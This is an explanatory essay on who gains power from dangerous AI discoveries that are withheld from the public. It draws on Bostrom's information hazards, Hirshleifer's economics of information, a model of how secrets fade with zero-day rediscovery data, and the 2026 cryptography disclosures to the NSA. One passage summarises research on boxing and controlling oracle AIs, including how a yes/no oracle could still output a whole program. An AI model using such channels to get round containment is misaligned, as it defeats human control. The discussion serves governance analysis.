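# Privileged access to withheld AI-generated knowledge as a source of power

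## Who still knows when a dangerous answer is withheld

AI systems have begun to make discoveries that their developers, or a government, judge too dangerous to publish. The researchers who ran the system and the reviewers who judged the discovery dangerous still know about it, and the developer has often told officials too. The decision to withhold it for safety gives these people privileged access, meaning that they know something true and useful that the rest of the world does not. Open questions in AI governance include what they can do with this knowledge, whether it gives them a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and how long such an advantage lasts.

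*Withheld knowledge* is an answer or discovery that someone keeps back in this way. The *withholding body* is the committee, company or agency that decides to keep it back, and a *sponsor* is a company or state that funds, hosts or has authority over that body. A *holder* is anyone who knows the content or can get it. An *outsider* is anyone affected by the knowledge who does not have it, usually nearly everybody.

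The simplest setting for the problem is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. The leading AI systems of 2026 also run code and carry out long tasks, but the oracle is still the clearest case because it can give anyone power only through an answer that a person reads and uses.

Suppose an oracle has given three answers. When asked about the mathematics of encryption, it found a way to break a cipher widely used to protect bank transfers and private messages. When asked how to make an industrial chemical more cheaply, it described a working process that also makes a weapon easier to build. When asked to check an engineering file, it proved that a major firm's brakes, used in millions of cars, fail under a condition that anyone could bring about. A reasonable committee might decide against publishing any of these answers.

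The committee fears an *information hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosophical catalogue of the ways knowledge can do damage, defines this as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. Because the definition covers only true information, a false recipe for a weapon is not an information hazard, and it is also useless to a weapon-maker. The answers that a body withholds as dangerous are mostly ones that work, so they also tend to be valuable.

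Whether information is hazardous also depends on one's point of view. In Bostrom's example, police who learn a criminal's whereabouts can arrest him, which may be good for everyone else, but for the criminal their knowledge is an information hazard. Bostrom calls it an *enemy hazard* when information makes an opponent stronger and so more of a threat, and a *competitiveness hazard* when it strengthens a rival. A body that withholds information normally sees itself as protecting people from both, but to an outsider that body may be the enemy or the rival.

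### Why somebody has to read the answer

A withholding body can rarely tell from the question alone whether an answer is dangerous. Most answers to a request for a cheaper chemical process would be harmless, but one might contain a detail that only a reader who knows enough about weapons would recognise as dangerous. So the body sends the answer to the experts best able to use it, and they will still know it even if the body later deletes every copy.

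There are partial ways round this, but withholding an answer normally narrows access to it without ending it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an oracle that refuses to answer whenever it predicts consequences that meet some rough test of catastrophe. If the refusal worked, there would be no text for anyone to hold. But somebody has to write the test, and somebody has to look at a sample of the refused answers to find out whether it is any good. Mechanical checking is only a limited substitute. A simple program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid without any person following the argument, but whether the result endangers anyone depends on facts outside the proof, such as how many banks rely on the cipher. A second AI system could do the screening, but whoever runs that system can probably get the text.

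### Text, bare fact and oracle

Holders differ in what they hold. The most obvious thing to hold is the withheld text itself, such as a method, a recipe or a proof. Bostrom calls the danger of spreading such detail a *data hazard*, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. A person with the text can act on it or pass it on, but only as far as their means allow. Breaking a cipher takes computers and intercepted messages. Running a chemical process takes a chemical plant, so a reviewer who has the full text but no plant can do little with it except sell it.

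Knowing only that a discovery exists is less than this, but it is more useful than it seems. Bostrom points out that a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that merely showing something is possible makes it likelier that someone else will manage it. An adversary has an enormous number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, and any hint about where to look shortens the search. Clumsy concealment can itself be the hint, because people infer that a closely guarded secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Since December 2026 the whole world has had this kind of limited knowledge about some weaknesses in internet cryptography. Two AI companies confirmed that the weaknesses exist but declined to publish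 their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

Knowing that a withheld answer exists is more useful when that knowledge is specific. An attacker gains very little from knowing that there is a weakness somewhere in public cryptography. But if the weak cipher is identified, a rival laboratory knows where to focus its computing time, and a bank knows which systems to replace first.

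Access to the oracle is the third kind and usually the strongest. Someone who can ask the question again can probably produce the text again, so destroying the file achieves little while the system is still running. The second attempt may take more computing time or more luck, but a person who knows that an answer exists has good reason to keep asking. They can also ask for things no reviewer has seen, such as a faster version of the attack, a way to use it without detection, or the next discovery. A person with access to the oracle who learns only the bare fact that an answer was withheld is therefore close to having the text, and telling a developer's own staff "we have withheld a result about this cipher" may amount to telling them the result.

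Accounts differ on how exclusive such access is. Acharya and Delaney argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that AI systems well ahead of the public ones increasingly stay inside companies, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers. Their example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that the company did not plan to release for months. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post for the safety research group Redwood Research, judged that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten, but Buck and Anders doubted that a company could still delay a release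 that long. They expected the trend to reverse if one company's AI began to speed up its own research, because a company that felt safely ahead would have less reason to release anything.

### The holders, from the laboratory outward

The developer's researchers still know a withheld answer, because they saw it before anyone decided that it was dangerous. They also have the question, the text, the records of the run and the oracle. Not every employee has this access. Buck and Anders note that AI companies keep some information in separate compartments, though they think a technical employee is still more than halfway from what a well-connected outside researcher knows to what the chief executive knows. Their overall guess is that an insider's private information is worth about as much as a crystal ball that sees two and a half months ahead. This is one person's median guess, which roughly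 matches what the company staff he asked believe, and it measures information useful for making AI go well, not the value of a broken cipher. It also compares insiders with an outsider who hears a lot of industry gossip, so the gap must be wider for an ordinary member of the public.

Reviewers also see the text of whatever reaches them and the arguments about why it is dangerous, though they may have no access to the oracle. A standing committee reads the most dangerous results from all projects, not just one as a researcher does, and can notice that two fit together. Outside reviewers may also have other employers, such as a university, a consultancy or a weapons contractor.

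Even a sponsor that never reads the withheld text counts as a holder, because it can ask for it. A company's management can request the file, and a government with legal authority over the company can perhaps do the same. Either may also be able to have a question put to the oracle. The sponsor's access is hard to measure from outside because most of it consists of requests that it could make but has not made. The sponsor's instructions, and the reports it receives, pass through many people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a similar chain for building an AI, running from voters through politicians, officials and contractors to a single technician who alters the code late at night, and observes that the same problem of trust recurs at every level.

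Briefed agencies see what the developer chooses or is obliged to show them, from the bare fact that an answer exists to the complete method. They are furthest from the oracle but often have the most means of using an answer. In the cryptography case, Anthropic (2026) stated jointly with OpenAI that the companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies told the National Security Agency, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An agency consulted in this way also has a say in how long everyone else goes without the withheld knowledge.

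Thieves and spies can also obtain the withheld answer at any point. Knowing it can make someone a target, a danger Bostrom calls a *knowing-too-much hazard*, so privileged access may be more of a burden than a benefit for a junior researcher or an outside reviewer.

Privileged access can also distort the decision to withhold. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in a short essay on secrecy and openness that access to deeper secrets brings status and is, for many insiders, the main source of their power. Kantrowitz described this culture but did not measure it. Still, people who gain from holding secrets have a reason to judge more information dangerous. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy is always a pretext, and he left open whether societies should restrict some research or stay committed to free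 inquiry.

### Power in the early writing on oracles

The first worry about oracles, AI systems confined to answering questions, was that the machine itself might have flawed goals. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) started from the premise that AI has no obvious limit at the human level, and that a system far above that level would have great power to direct the future according to its goals. Making such a system safe in general had proved very hard, so they examined the smaller problem of controlling one that only answered questions. They still found this a considerable challenge.

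In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that the person asking the questions could misuse even an oracle that works exactly as intended, because it would be a source of immense power and might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The operator might have no legitimate claim to that power and might not use it for the common good.

Bostrom compared the oracle with a *genie*, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a *sovereign*, which pursues long-range aims on its own. The oracle is the easiest to contain, and by that measure the safest, while the sovereign is the most dangerous. But an oracle and a genie both give great power to whoever controls them, whereas a designer could in principle build a sovereign that gave no person or group special influence and resisted capture. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*,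 a chapter guide for an online reading group, therefore noted that the order of safety is less obvious once one considers the dependence on a single human. In the discussion below the guide, the writer Clay Farris Naff argued that institutions normally restrain ambitious and aggressive leaders, and that control of an oracle could free them from that restraint. He saw this as a reason to want an AI that can refuse a genocidal command.

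Limiting the form of an oracle's answers does not remove the difficulty. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for things it cannot do itself. Bostrom observed that even one restricted to "yes" and "no" could deliver a complete computer program if the user asked whether each bit of the code is a zero. A 100-kilobyte program would take about 800,000 questions, which would be tedious for a person to ask but which a script could ask easily. Letting only a designated authority ask questions is not enough either, since someone could corrupt or blackmail that authority. He thought the rules for which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and spread the answers could matter a great deal.

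His argument is about control of a general, superhuman oracle. A reviewer who has read one dangerous answer has far less power than such control would give, as does a company whose rivals run comparable systems, though how much less depends on the answer.

### Who could gain from each answer

The answer that breaks the cipher is worth most to an organization that already collects other people's messages. An intelligence agency with large computers could use it to read intercepted messages it had stored. A criminal with the same answer could target payments. The developer and its sponsor could benefit without attacking anyone, by moving their own systems to a safer cipher before outsiders learned that theirs was vulnerable. An attacker benefits only while others still trust the broken cipher, so anyone who exploits the answer has an interest in the flaw staying secret.

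Someone who holds the chemical process can profit from ordinary manufacturing, without building a weapon. A manufacturer that has the text can make the product for less than its competitors and sell it at the usual price, and the product need not reveal how it was made. Withholding the process then gives one firm a monopoly on a civilian improvement, at the expense of customers and rivals. A state that sponsors the withholding body could take both the cheap supply and the weapon. A reviewer without a plant would have to find a buyer for the text to profit from it.

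Exploiting the unsafe brakes takes the least access. A trader who knows only that the proof exists can bet against the firm's shares, and a competitor can time an advertising campaign. Someone with the proof itself could blackmail the firm, and a hostile state could use the fault for sabotage. Meanwhile, buyers keep paying the price of a car with working brakes. This is close to what Bostrom calls an *information asymmetry hazard*, where one side of a transaction may know something the other does not and the market fails as a result. He suggests that some of these hazards come from partial information, and that the best response may be to provide more. The body withholding the proof could announce that the cars are unsafe without revealing how to make the brakes fail. Drivers could then stop driving them, and the trader would no longer have private information to trade on. Partial disclosure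 works less well for the cipher, because any capable attacker would know where to look once the broken system was named.

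## What exclusive knowledge is worth and how quickly the advantage fades

A trader who hears early about the faulty brakes and bets against the manufacturer's shares makes money, but whoever took the other side of the bet loses the same amount, and no car becomes safer. More generally, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that knowing something before everyone else can pay very well while bringing little or no benefit to society.

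Hirshleifer's simplest case is *foreknowledge*, which means learning early what everybody will see later, such as next year's weather. He imagined a community in which each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone gives good weather a 60% chance. People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn next year, either only if the weather is good or only if it is bad. On his assumptions, a good-weather claim costs 0.3 units of present corn, while a bad-weather claim costs 0.5 because corn is scarcer in a bad year.

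Now one person learns for certain that the weather will be good. His 80 bad-weather claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so he sells them for 40 units of present corn and buys 133 good-weather claims. Next year he has 333 units instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so his neighbours have 133 fewer between them. If a forecaster had told the whole community instead, the price of a bad-weather claim would have dropped to zero at once, and everyone would have ended up with the same 200 units as without the forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such a public forecast.

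The informed person can gain even more by speculating. He spends his entire wealth of 200 units on good-weather claims at the old price, then announces what he knows. The price rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333. So someone who holds a secret and argues for publishing it may already have placed bets that will pay off once it is published.

Public knowledge becomes useful once people can change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow two and a half extra units next year, but must choose whether to grow them for good weather or for bad. At the old prices, growing for bad weather is more profitable, even for someone who knows the weather will be good, because he can sell claims to a crop that will never exist. If everyone knew the weather would be good, they would all grow for good weather and there would be more to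 eat.

Hirshleifer thought that much of this carries over to *discovery*, which means finding something that stays hidden until somebody works it out, such as a property of a material or a mathematical fact. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to enforce the patent. He could instead have bet on the price of cotton, or on land suited to growing it. Such profits need not be related to how useful the invention is. Hirshleifer also described their limits. The inventor may have little money to bet, may struggle to convince a buyer that the information is real, and cannot rule out that something else will move the price.

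Even if the argument holds, some secrets benefit society. A firm that secretly uses the cheaper chemical process uses fewer resources per tonne, and a bank that quietly replaces a weak cipher protects its deposits. But a secret's high private value is not evidence of high public value, and people may spend much more to get a secret than it is worth to society as a whole.

### What turns knowledge into an edge

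Knowledge gives its holder an edge only if outsiders lack it and the holder can act on it without giving it away. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI might affect 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars had collected. Two of them are that advantage comes from using a capability rather than possessing it, and that superiority is fleeting.

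Using a secret without revealing it is often hard. A thief who breaks the bank cipher and empties accounts alerts the bank, while an intelligence agency that only reads messages may leave no sign. The chemical manufacturer is in between, since cutting its prices would show rivals that its costs have fallen.

The *exclusivity window* is the time between a discovery and the moment outsiders also have it. It can close because the secret leaks, because the holder uses it in a way that exposes it, or because someone else makes the same discovery independently (*independent rediscovery*). The holder can guard against leaks and careless use but has almost no control over rediscovery.

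### A simple model of a fading secret

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real secret. Suppose a secret is worth *v* a year for as long as it stays exclusive. Let *r* be the discount rate, which makes money next year worth a little less than money now. Let λ be the yearly rate of independent rediscovery and μ the yearly rate of leaks or exposure through use. If these rates are constant, the chance that the secret is still exclusive after *t* years is e^(−(λ+μ)t), and discounting multiplies the value by a further e^(−rt). Adding up the discounted value over all future years gives:

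expected value = v / (r + λ + μ)

If v = 100, r = 0.05 and μ = 0, a secret that nobody ever rediscovers is worth 2,000. With λ = 0.06, or roughly a 6% chance of rediscovery each year, it is worth about 909. With λ = 1, it is worth about 95, which is less than one year's income from a secret sure to last. At that rate, rediscovery takes a year on average and has a 63% chance of happening within the first twelve months.

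In the model, the chance of rediscovery also affects how a holder uses the secret. Suppose aggressive use doubles the yearly value to 200 but raises μ from 0 to 0.5. The expected value then falls from 909 to 328 when λ is 0.06, but rises from 95 to 129 when λ is 1. Doubling *v* raises the expected value only if the added exposure, μ, is smaller than r + λ. A holder who expects others to find the secret soon therefore has reason to use it hard and early, which could be worse for outsiders than patient exploitation.

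### How often people find the same flaw

The best measurements of λ come from software security, where people keep records of who found which flaw and when. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which no public fix exists, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a private group whose researchers had found nearly all the underlying flaws themselves. They checked whether anyone else had since made each flaw public.

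The lifetime estimates come from 127 exploits with a known date of discovery. Outsiders had published some of the underlying flaws, but many were still secret when the data ended, so a plain average of their ages would have been too low. The estimates instead use a survival curve, as medical researchers do when some patients outlive a study. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.5. Lifetimes showed no statistically detectable difference by type of flaw, platform or whether the source code was open, though the sample was small.

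Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of a stockpile goes stale between clear-outs if its owner regularly discards dead exploits. The median share was 5.76% with yearly clear-outs and 0.87% with clear-outs every 90 days. Over the full 14 years it was about 40%. A λ of 0.06 comes from the yearly figure, but it does not fit well with the average lifetime. If the rate of loss is constant, as they judged it roughly to be, a life of 6.9 years implies a λ of 0.145, more than twice as high. The two probably differ partly because the yearly figure is a median across years that varied widely. The yearly stockpile also included exploits whose fate was uncertain or that software changes had disabled, which the lifetime estimate left out, and this probably explains the rest of the difference.

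Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when at least two parties had reported it independently. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android, with Chrome at 10.8%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

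The table applies the model to these figures, again with v = 100, r = 0.05 and μ = 0. A yearly share *p* converts to λ = −ln(1 − p). *Taking Stock* treats its shares as yearly in its comparison with RAND, and the table does the same.

| Measurement | λ per year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly share of a stockpile | about 0.06 | 909 |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | 513 |
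| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 0.136 | 538 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 0.247 | 337 |

The estimates disagree partly because different people were looking for the flaws. The RAND data describe a group that built exploits for private use, and Ablon and Bogart suggested that such groups look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report what they find. The reported flaws may also be easier to find. However, Herr and colleagues could observe a second discovery only between the first report and the public fix, which lowers their estimate, since few people report a flaw that the maker has already repaired. Their records miss even the best-known case, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. A Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

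The numbers in *Taking Stock* also changed between versions. The July 2017 version counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated, and correcting the data lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. In the July abstract, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped the thought experiment about flaws held by intelligence agencies from the October revision, so the one-third figure is best left aside.

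Neither study's data could include anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. If a foreign intelligence agency finds the same flaw and starts using it, no public record changes, and the original holder still believes the secret is exclusive. The true λ must therefore be higher than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

There is less evidence about μ. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits become useless because someone rewrites the software, and less often because another researcher finds the flaw. None believed they had lost an exploit through a leak or a customer's use of it, though they admitted they rarely know what customers do. The rate of rewriting should also be added to the denominator, because rewriting destroys the secret's value without revealing it.

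Knowledge of software flaws may be unusually easy to restrict to a few people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how AI companies might protect the techniques behind their models. These are often compact ideas that a person can remember and reveal in a conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen in view. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. A withheld mathematical result is also very compact, so its μ probably depends more on how many people have read it than on how well the developer guards its computers.

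### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

A British case shows how long a mathematical secret can last, and how little its holder may get from it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed, like everyone else, that this was unavoidable. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report describing an odd way to protect a phone call. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and, knowing exactly what noise was added, subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, even though the caller and the recipient have never shared a secret.

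Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that once he had asked whether ordinary encryption could work in the same way, he needed only a few minutes to prove that it could. He wrote this up in a secret paper in January 1970. Practical methods took longer. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks proposed that the receiver multiply two large primes and send out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

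Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Both know a number *x* and a modulus *q*, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends x^a, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends x^b. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both get x^(ab), which they can use as the key. Ellis said the idea was obvious once someone else had thought of it.

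Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea publicly in June 1976 and published the same key agreement as Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ's lead was a little over six years on the general idea and about three years and four months on RSA. Williamson circulated his key agreement internally only three months before the public version appeared, though he had thought of it much earlier.

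There is no sign that the British work leaked to Diffie and Hellman. According to the US Department of Defense's short profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, they did not know of it. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the two sides had made the invention in parallel. Open researchers also had some ideas that GCHQ had not anticipated, such as the first published scheme based on the *knapsack problem*, a different kind of mathematical puzzle. Ellis noted, however, that such schemes turned out to be weak.

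GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead. Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Public-key cryptography is most useful to strangers with no earlier arrangement, such as a shop and a customer. Soldiers communicate within a chain of command that can hand out keys, so the need was less obvious. The British also never thought of digital signatures. The first military device to use the method, the STU-III secure telephone, came only in the 1980s, long after the academics had published. In the model's terms, *v* was close to zero, so even a long exclusivity window was worth very little.

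This verdict calls for caution. Ellis began from the armed forces' trouble with distributing keys, so somebody at GCHQ did see at least one military use. He also declined to mention any specific applications, so there may have been some. And GCHQ did not publish its claim until December 1997, two decades after the method had become public, when almost the only thing still secret was who had been first.

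One case is not enough to establish a rate, but a wait of three to six years is in line with the software figures. Outsiders know about this case because the rediscovery happened and GCHQ later told its side. A mathematical secret that nobody has rediscovered would not be on the public record. Some secrets lasted longer. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers that IBM and the US National Security Agency knew in the 1970s, stayed out of the open literature for well over a decade.

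### Secrets about nature and secrets about plans

Secrets about nature or mathematics may fade faster than secrets about one organization's plans. Prime numbers are the same for everyone, and anyone with the skill can study them without access to GCHQ. A company's plan to buy a rival exists only in the heads and files of the people making it. Outsiders can steal it or infer it from clues, but they cannot derive it from first principles. So λ is positive for the mathematical fact and close to zero for the plan.

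But the plan is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, because everyone will learn of the purchase when the company announces it. Suppose the announcement comes in six months, with v = 100 a year, r = 0.05 and a leak rate of μ = 0.1. Counting only the value up to the announcement, the secret is worth about 48. A mathematical secret with the same yearly value and a λ of 0.06 is worth 909. The plan would have to earn almost twenty times as much per year to match it. A takeover could earn that much, but the comparison shows that a low λ alone does not make a secret durable.

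The claim is therefore more about how secrets become known than how quickly. Others can discover a fact about nature even if its holder never makes a mistake, while a plan is revealed by people who know it or by being carried out. Long-lived organizational secrets, such as the identity of a spy, may well last longer than a mathematical result that many people are hunting for, but an obscure theorem will stay secret longer than a plan for next quarter. None of the studies above tracked organizational secrets, so there is no measured rate to compare with the software figures.

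A case can fit more than one category, as the faulty brakes do. The proof came from one firm's engineering file, which outsiders do not have. But the fault is a physical property of millions of cars, and anyone can buy one and take it apart.

### What AI does to the rate

All the rates measured so far concern human bug-hunters, who differ in training, tools and taste. Two people who ask similar AI systems the same question are more likely to get the same answer. The developers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, have seen this happen since the start of 2026. One of them, Willy Tarreau, wrote in a message reproduced by Willison (2026) that reports of security flaws had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were correct. He added that every day the team now saw different people report the same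 bug, which had never happened before.

Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, said on a security mailing list that duplicate reports arrived within the few days it takes to release a fix (greg k-h, 2026). According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day when they use AI (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded in a post that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*).

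These reports do not show that three days is the typical window. If it were, λ would be about 122 and a secret worth 100 a year would have an expected value of less than 1. The maintainers see duplicate reports, but they cannot see flaws that one person found and kept secret, and they have not published what share of all AI-found flaws has a second finder. Linux is also among the most closely searched software in the world. Years might pass before anyone used AI to search an obscure program that controls pumps.

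*PROBE* (2026), a controlled comparison, helps explain the duplicates. It measured how much the bugs found by AI agents overlapped with each other and with bugs found by people. For the typical type of bug, two runs of the small model GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as one run did with the human finds. Different models also tended to find the same bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna had missed in all nine of its runs, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna had found in all nine. If the models had found bugs at random within each category, the chance would have stayed between 12% and 17%. A λ based on human data is therefore a poor guide to how soon another AI will find what one AI has found.

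Rediscovery does not require a leading model if the searcher knows where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the files containing 95 real flaws that their company's AI had discovered, without saying what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the flaws over four attempts, at a cost of $128. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten together missed only 11, nine of which were in programs written in C. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells this kind of analysis. Naming the files also made the task much easier, since a real searcher would have to choose among thousands, but a rival who has heard which component contains a withheld flaw would be in the same position as the models.

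Finding a flaw still depended a good deal on luck. When a model found one, it usually did so in only some of its four attempts. A rival with the same model may therefore not have the holder's answer yet, but can easily try again.

### When several laboratories have similar models

If each of *m* rival laboratories would find a secret independently at a yearly rate ρ, then λ is mρ. With four rivals at a rate of 0.2 each, λ is 0.8, and the secret worth 100 a year has an expected value of about 118. But the laboratories' discoveries are not independent, which changes the result a great deal.

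*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested how well eight AI agents find vulnerabilities in proposed software changes. The four leading models, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5, came from four different laboratories, and each found about 75% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, any three of them together would have found more than 98%, but the top three together found about 90%. The four weaker agents found only one vulnerability that the top four had missed, and 23 escaped all eight, many more than expected by chance.

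When a discovery is within reach of current models, every leading laboratory can probably make it, and the edge lasts until another asks the right question. For software that everyone is checking, that may take days. When only the newest model can make the discovery, λ stays close to zero until a rival trains something as good, and then it jumps. The same tests give an idea of the size of such a jump, since GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed and missed only four that the older model had found. A constant λ fits neither case very well. The exclusivity window is better thought of as the time a rival takes to reach the same ability plus the time until it happens to look.

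The length of that delay depends partly on secrecy about the models. If companies now release models within months of training them, as Buck and Anders believe, then an advantage from a better model should usually last months too. It could last longer if the leader kept its best model private, or if the search took so much computing power that rivals would not attempt it without knowing there was something to find.

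The first laboratory may keep its advantage over everyone else even after a second makes the same discovery. In the model, the secret becomes worthless after the first rediscovery, which is right if the finder publishes. But a rival may also withhold the answer, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found separately in 2026. Two holders of the chemical process might compete and drive the price down, but if the secret is how to break a cipher, both could keep reading other people's messages, and outsiders would be no better protected than before.

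A holder with access to the oracle can keep its lead even if each secret is short-lived, because it can replace the secrets it loses. If secrets are found and lost at constant rates, the average number held is the number found per year divided by the yearly loss rate, λ + μ. The group in the RAND study found about 15 exploitable flaws a year, and with a λ of 0.145 it would hold about 100 at any time. An AI laboratory whose secrets lasted only a year on average would need to find 100 a year to hold as many.

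## How a state can use discoveries it is told about in secret

An AI laboratory with its own oracle can replace its secrets as they expire. An intelligence agency without an oracle can also keep getting new secrets if companies that run one report their discoveries to it. In 2026 American AI companies reported weaknesses in cryptography to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's cybersecurity staff help protect American networks, while its signals intelligence staff intercept and decode foreign communications. Britain also combines these two jobs in one agency, GCHQ, whose mathematicians invented public-key cryptography in secret. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps the public and businesses stay safe online.

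The two jobs conflict because the agency's targets and the people it protects use the same technology. A foreign diplomat's phone and an American bank's website probably rely on the same few public ciphers, so repairing a weakness for the bank also repairs it for the diplomat. While only the agency knows about the weakness, it can read the diplomat's messages and the bank seems to lose nothing. But a criminal or a hostile state may find the same weakness, and the bank cannot prepare for a risk it doesn't know about.

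An agency can soften the conflict by quietly moving its own government to another cipher, but this leaves everyone else, including banks, exposed on the old one. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, complained to Reuters that one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

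### From report to exposure

When a company reports a weakness in a cipher, the agency's mathematicians check that it is real, work out which systems use the cipher and estimate how much computing an attack would take. Defenders need that estimate to decide how urgently to replace the cipher, but a codebreaker would want it too. Even a purely defensive assessment can therefore give the agency much of what it needs to plan an attack.

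Next the agency decides, alone or with other parts of government, whether to keep the discovery secret or disclose it. It can also do something in between, such as urging people to change ciphers without explaining why.

If the agency exploits the discovery, what it gains depends on what the cipher does. Some ciphers hide messages, and a codebreaker who defeats one can read recorded traffic unnoticed. Others produce digital signatures, which prove who sent something. An attacker who can forge these signatures could sign a malicious software update and take over every machine that installs it. Forgery is riskier because the victim may later find the false update.

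Once a software flaw becomes public, a state can exploit it on each machine only until the owner installs the fix. A weakness in a cipher can stay useful for longer, because a new cipher protects only the messages people send after switching to it. An agency that has stored encrypted traffic for ten years can keep decoding that archive after the weakness is public. It can therefore advise everyone to change ciphers and still read the old messages, as can any other state that has an archive and learns the method.

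### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

The private talks between the Trump administration and the AI companies began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

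The government was already preparing for future quantum computers, a different threat to the same ciphers. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up the move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which means ciphers designed to resist such computers.

After hearing from the companies, the government asked them to pause the work. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and that OpenAI paused too. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI kept testing after officials asked them to stop expanding the research. The Reuters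 and Brussels Times accounts could both be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but still tested what each new model could do.

The public first heard of the discoveries on Wednesday, December 2, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office stated jointly that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum ciphers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

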